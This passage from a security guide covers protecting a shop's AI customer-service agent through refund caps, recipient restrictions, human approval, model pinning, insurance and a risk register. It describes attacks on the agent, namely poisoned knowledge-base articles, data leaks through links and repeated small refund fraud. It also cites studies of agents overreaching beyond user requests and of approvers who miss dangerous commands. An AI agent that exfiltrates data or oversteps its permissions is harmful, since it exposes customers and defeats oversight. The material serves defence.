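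Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can concentrate on defending against one plan, which would save 900,000 lives if the attacker chose that plan, or protect partly against both, which would save 800,000 in either case. Plan B has the higher score, so the formula favours spending everything on B.

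Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and then he uses it. Otherwise he switches to A. The expected number of lives saved is:

- Concentrating on B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Protecting against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

If the attacker can't learn much in advance, concentrating on B is the better choice. The best choice therefore depends on how much the attacker can learn in advance, which the likelihood scores don't include.

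An attacker can learn a lot about the shop's agent by sending a few emails. Suppose the shop scores large refunds at 16 (likelihood 4 × consequence 4) and small refunds at 6 (likelihood 2 × consequence 3), and spends its budget on large refunds. An attacker whose $400 request fails then asks for $90 several times. The likelihood of 2 is no longer right, because blocking large refund fraud made small refunds a more likely target. For any row that strangers can reach, the shop should assume that somebody will try the attack, and rank the row by what would happen next.

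Likelihood is still useful for failures that nobody causes on purpose. The shop can count how often the model misstates the returns policy in 500 ordinary emails and multiply that rate by the cost of a mistake. This works because customers don't choose their questions to find the model's weakest answer.

### Removing a capability or restricting it

Deleting the agent's copy field would prevent it from copying replies to outside addresses, whether an attacker or a model mistake caused the attempt. The shop would have no new control to maintain, and customers who want a partner to see a reply can forward it themselves. Removal is the strongest remedy where few people would miss the capability, but the shop can't remove the agent's ability to reply.

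The shop can enforce limits outside the model on a capability it needs, in line with the NCSC's advice to plan for a misled model. The mail software should take the recipient's address from the authenticated customer's account and ignore any address the model supplies. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the AI developers' industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly suggests allowing email only to approved recipients, but notes that such restrictions can make an agent less useful. An attacker who can change the address on the account would still receive the data, so the shop should confirm any change through the old address.

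A reply sent only to the right customer can still leak data through an image link, so the mail software should also remove images and links that point outside the shop's own website. The same rule would remove a link to a fake refund page, but a poisoned article could still give customers a false phone number.

A detector makes sense where a fixed rule can't describe the harm, as with promised delivery dates. It should fail differently from the detectors already in place, so that it catches attacks they miss. For false phone numbers, a script could compare every number in a reply with the shop's list. This method differs enough from a classifier that looks for injected instructions that the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But each detector adds false refusals, and none limits what an attacker gains from a message that gets through.

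### What human approval can and can't do

An employee can notice what a fixed rule would miss, such as a claim that doesn't match its attached photo. But people who approve many requests stop reading them carefully, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each session included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

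Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most approvals with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Some of the decline may reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly probably see more requests. Even so, a 5% refusal rate is far too low for a company to rely on.

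The results also show that a reviewer like this would add little to the automated one. The automated reviewer let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those, so requiring both to approve would still have let through 110.

People did better in a shorter task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or rejected each action. A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The group that judged each action blocked about 20 percentage points more of the excessive actions than the group with rules, and did at least as well as a third group that relied on an automated reviewer.

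The standing rules failed largely because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved the agent's requests. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules. Yan's study supports human approval for short sessions in which bad requests are common. An employee who handles refunds all day may see one false claim among a hundred honest ones, which is closer to the conditions in Anthropic's experiment.

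The request also has to show what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. In the shop example, a $90 refund for a broken lamp looks fine until the employee learns it is the customer's fifth refund that month.

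Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on such requests. The paper recommends making consequential actions easier to review and showing whether an action can be undone. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

Companies can reduce approval requests by enforcing limits first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%, but cautions that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to frequent requests in commercial agents is often an automated reviewer that users have little control over.

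The shop should therefore ask an employee to approve a refund only when it would bring the customer's refunds for the month above $300, the limit in its Target Profile. The screen should show the customer's earlier refunds next to the new claim. A manager can occasionally add a false claim to the queue to check whether the employee still notices.

Approval suits the knowledge base better because the shop adds few articles, none is urgent, and the reviewer can read the whole text. The reviewer should be someone other than the employee who imported the article, and should see it as plain text, with any hidden words visible and the changes since the last version marked. The search index should accept only the approved version. If a bad article still gets through, the shop needs a way to withdraw it at once and to find the customers who received replies based on it.

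### Limiting the loss from refunds

Suppose several customers use false claims to get a total of 40 refunds a day, each for $90. Every refund is below the $100 cap. The shop loses 40 × $90 = $3,600 a day, or $25,200 over the seven days before the weekly log review.

The shop can add a cap of $1,000 a day on all the agent's refunds together. If *n* is the number of false refunds requested per day, *r* the amount of each, *C* the daily cap and *d* the number of days until somebody notices, the loss is at most

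*L* = *d* × min(*nr*, *C*)

The cap limits the loss per day, and more frequent review reduces the number of days:

| | Weekly review | Daily review |
|---|---|---|
| No daily cap | $25,200 | $3,600 |
| Cap of $1,000 a day | $7,000 | $1,000 |

These figures assume that the employee recognises the fraud at the first review. Currently, the employee looks only for rejected refunds and would see none of the 40. With the daily cap, the payment service would accept 11 refunds of $90 and reject the other 29, so the cap would also make the fraud visible. A fraud that stays under the cap would still go unnoticed, so the employee should review accepted refunds too.

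The payment service should count every refund requested with the agent's credential toward the cap. A thief who stole the credential could then obtain only $1,000 a day, instead of $500,000 from one script. The daily reviewer has to use the payment service's records, because the thief's requests never appear in the agent's logs.

Honest customers share the same cap. If they normally receive $600 a day, a fraud that starts in the morning could use up the rest of the cap, and later customers would have to wait for an employee. Someone could also use up the cap deliberately to disrupt the shop. The limit of $300 per customer makes this harder, since 40 refunds of $90 would require 14 accounts. The shop should set the daily cap somewhat above its total refunds on a busy day and raise it by hand after a recall or a bad delivery.

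### Fixing the model version

To reduce the risk of invented returns terms, the shop can ask its supplier for a fixed model version. It can also log which version answers each request, because Yang received answers from a model he hadn't requested. Before the shop moves to a new version, the tester repeats the attack emails and a set of ordinary questions about returns. Suppliers eventually retire old models, so a fixed version only gives the shop time to test the next one.

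The current model can invent terms too. The software could add the official returns policy to every reply about returns, as text that the model can't edit. Customers would then at least have the correct terms if the model got them wrong.

### Transferring the risk to an insurer

The shop may want an insurer to pay for some of the losses that remain. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products as of May 2026. The 26 consist of 14 products that offer some cover for AI, six ordinary kinds of policy such as cyber and crime insurance, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently coded every combination from public material:

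| Code | Meaning | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material names the threat, or describes cover broad enough to include it | 243 |
| Silent | The product neither clearly covers nor excludes the threat, so a claim would depend on disputed wording | 127 |
| Excluded | The product rules the threat out | 91 |
| No position | The product doesn't address the threat, or there is too little evidence | 969 |

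Whether a threat is excluded often depends more on the insurer than on the threat. A single W. R. Berkley exclusion rules out 39 of the 55 threats, and exclusions in liability policies for design professionals rule out 33, although other companies cover many of these threats. Two excluded threats have no affirmative cover from any insurer: employees' use of AI tools that their company hasn't approved, and a company's false statements about its own AI.

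Insurance cover is mostly unclear for attacks that run up a company's bill for its model, such as the long emails that the shop's analyst had to consider. It is also unclear for the combination of private data, untrusted text and outside communication that Meta's rule is meant to prevent, because no product affirmatively covers it and none excludes it. For that combination, Leung and colleagues recommend changing the system before looking for insurance. Invented answers are much easier to insure, and eight products publicly offer cover for them.

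"Affirmative" means only that an insurer claims to cover the threat. An insurer could receive this code for mentioning "hallucination" on a product page, so Leung and colleagues treat their count as an upper limit. They didn't examine contracts, which contain the payment limits, conditions and exceptions that determine the outcome of a claim. They also had no data on how often insurers pay.

The number of products that cover a threat is also a poor guide to how common the threat is. A companion study of 3,054 incidents found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although seven products cover it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products cover it.

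The shop should therefore describe the incidents it could face to the insurer and ask for a written answer. For example, it could ask whether the policy pays when the agent itself issues 40 refunds based on false claims. Even a good policy only replaces money, so it does little for a customer whose card details were stolen.

### Accepting a risk and keeping a register

The shop can reasonably accept the risk that someone will extract its system prompt. It may also accept a loss of up to $1,000 a day from false refunds, if the person who approves this has authority over that amount. Accepting a risk is a poor choice when the harm would fall mainly on customers, who haven't agreed to it.

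A *gap register* records each decision with the risk, its owner, the evidence and an expiry date. The entries below are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Risk | Owner | Decision | Evidence | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small refunds on false claims | Head of payments | Limit to $300 per customer a month without approval and $1,000 a day in total; accept the rest | Both limits held on every payment route | 30 June 2027 |
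| Customer data copied to an outside address | Lead developer | Remove the copy field; take the recipient from the account | 50 test emails, none delivered outside | 30 June 2027 |
| Poisoned knowledge-base article | Support manager | Review every article; remove outside links | Reviewer found three of four planted articles | 31 March 2027 |
| Disclosure of the system prompt | Lead developer | Accept | The prompt contains no credentials | 30 June 2027 |

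The reviewer's miss belongs in the register because it shows that the risk has shrunk but not disappeared. It is also a good reason to set an earlier expiry date. When an entry expires, the owner has to recheck the evidence and renew the decision, or the gap counts as open.

The shop should reopen an entry before it expires if a change or incident could undermine the decision. For instance, if the shop gives its agent a tool for issuing discount vouchers, the refund limits won't apply to those vouchers. A new data source, a new model version or a wider permission can also undermine an old decision, as can an incident, including one at another company with a similar agent. A revised threat list may also contain an attack that the shop never considered.

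The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) similarly recommends that developers and operators repeat their threat modelling and risk management when they add or update a setting (provision 3.1.1). A later European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), calls for organisations to treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security, according to *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions.

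A signed acceptance covers only the risks on the list. If the head of payments accepts a loss of $1,000 a day from false claims, that decision doesn't cover the risk that an employee raises the cap and shares the proceeds with a customer. Nobody has assessed that risk, so it needs its own entry and decision.
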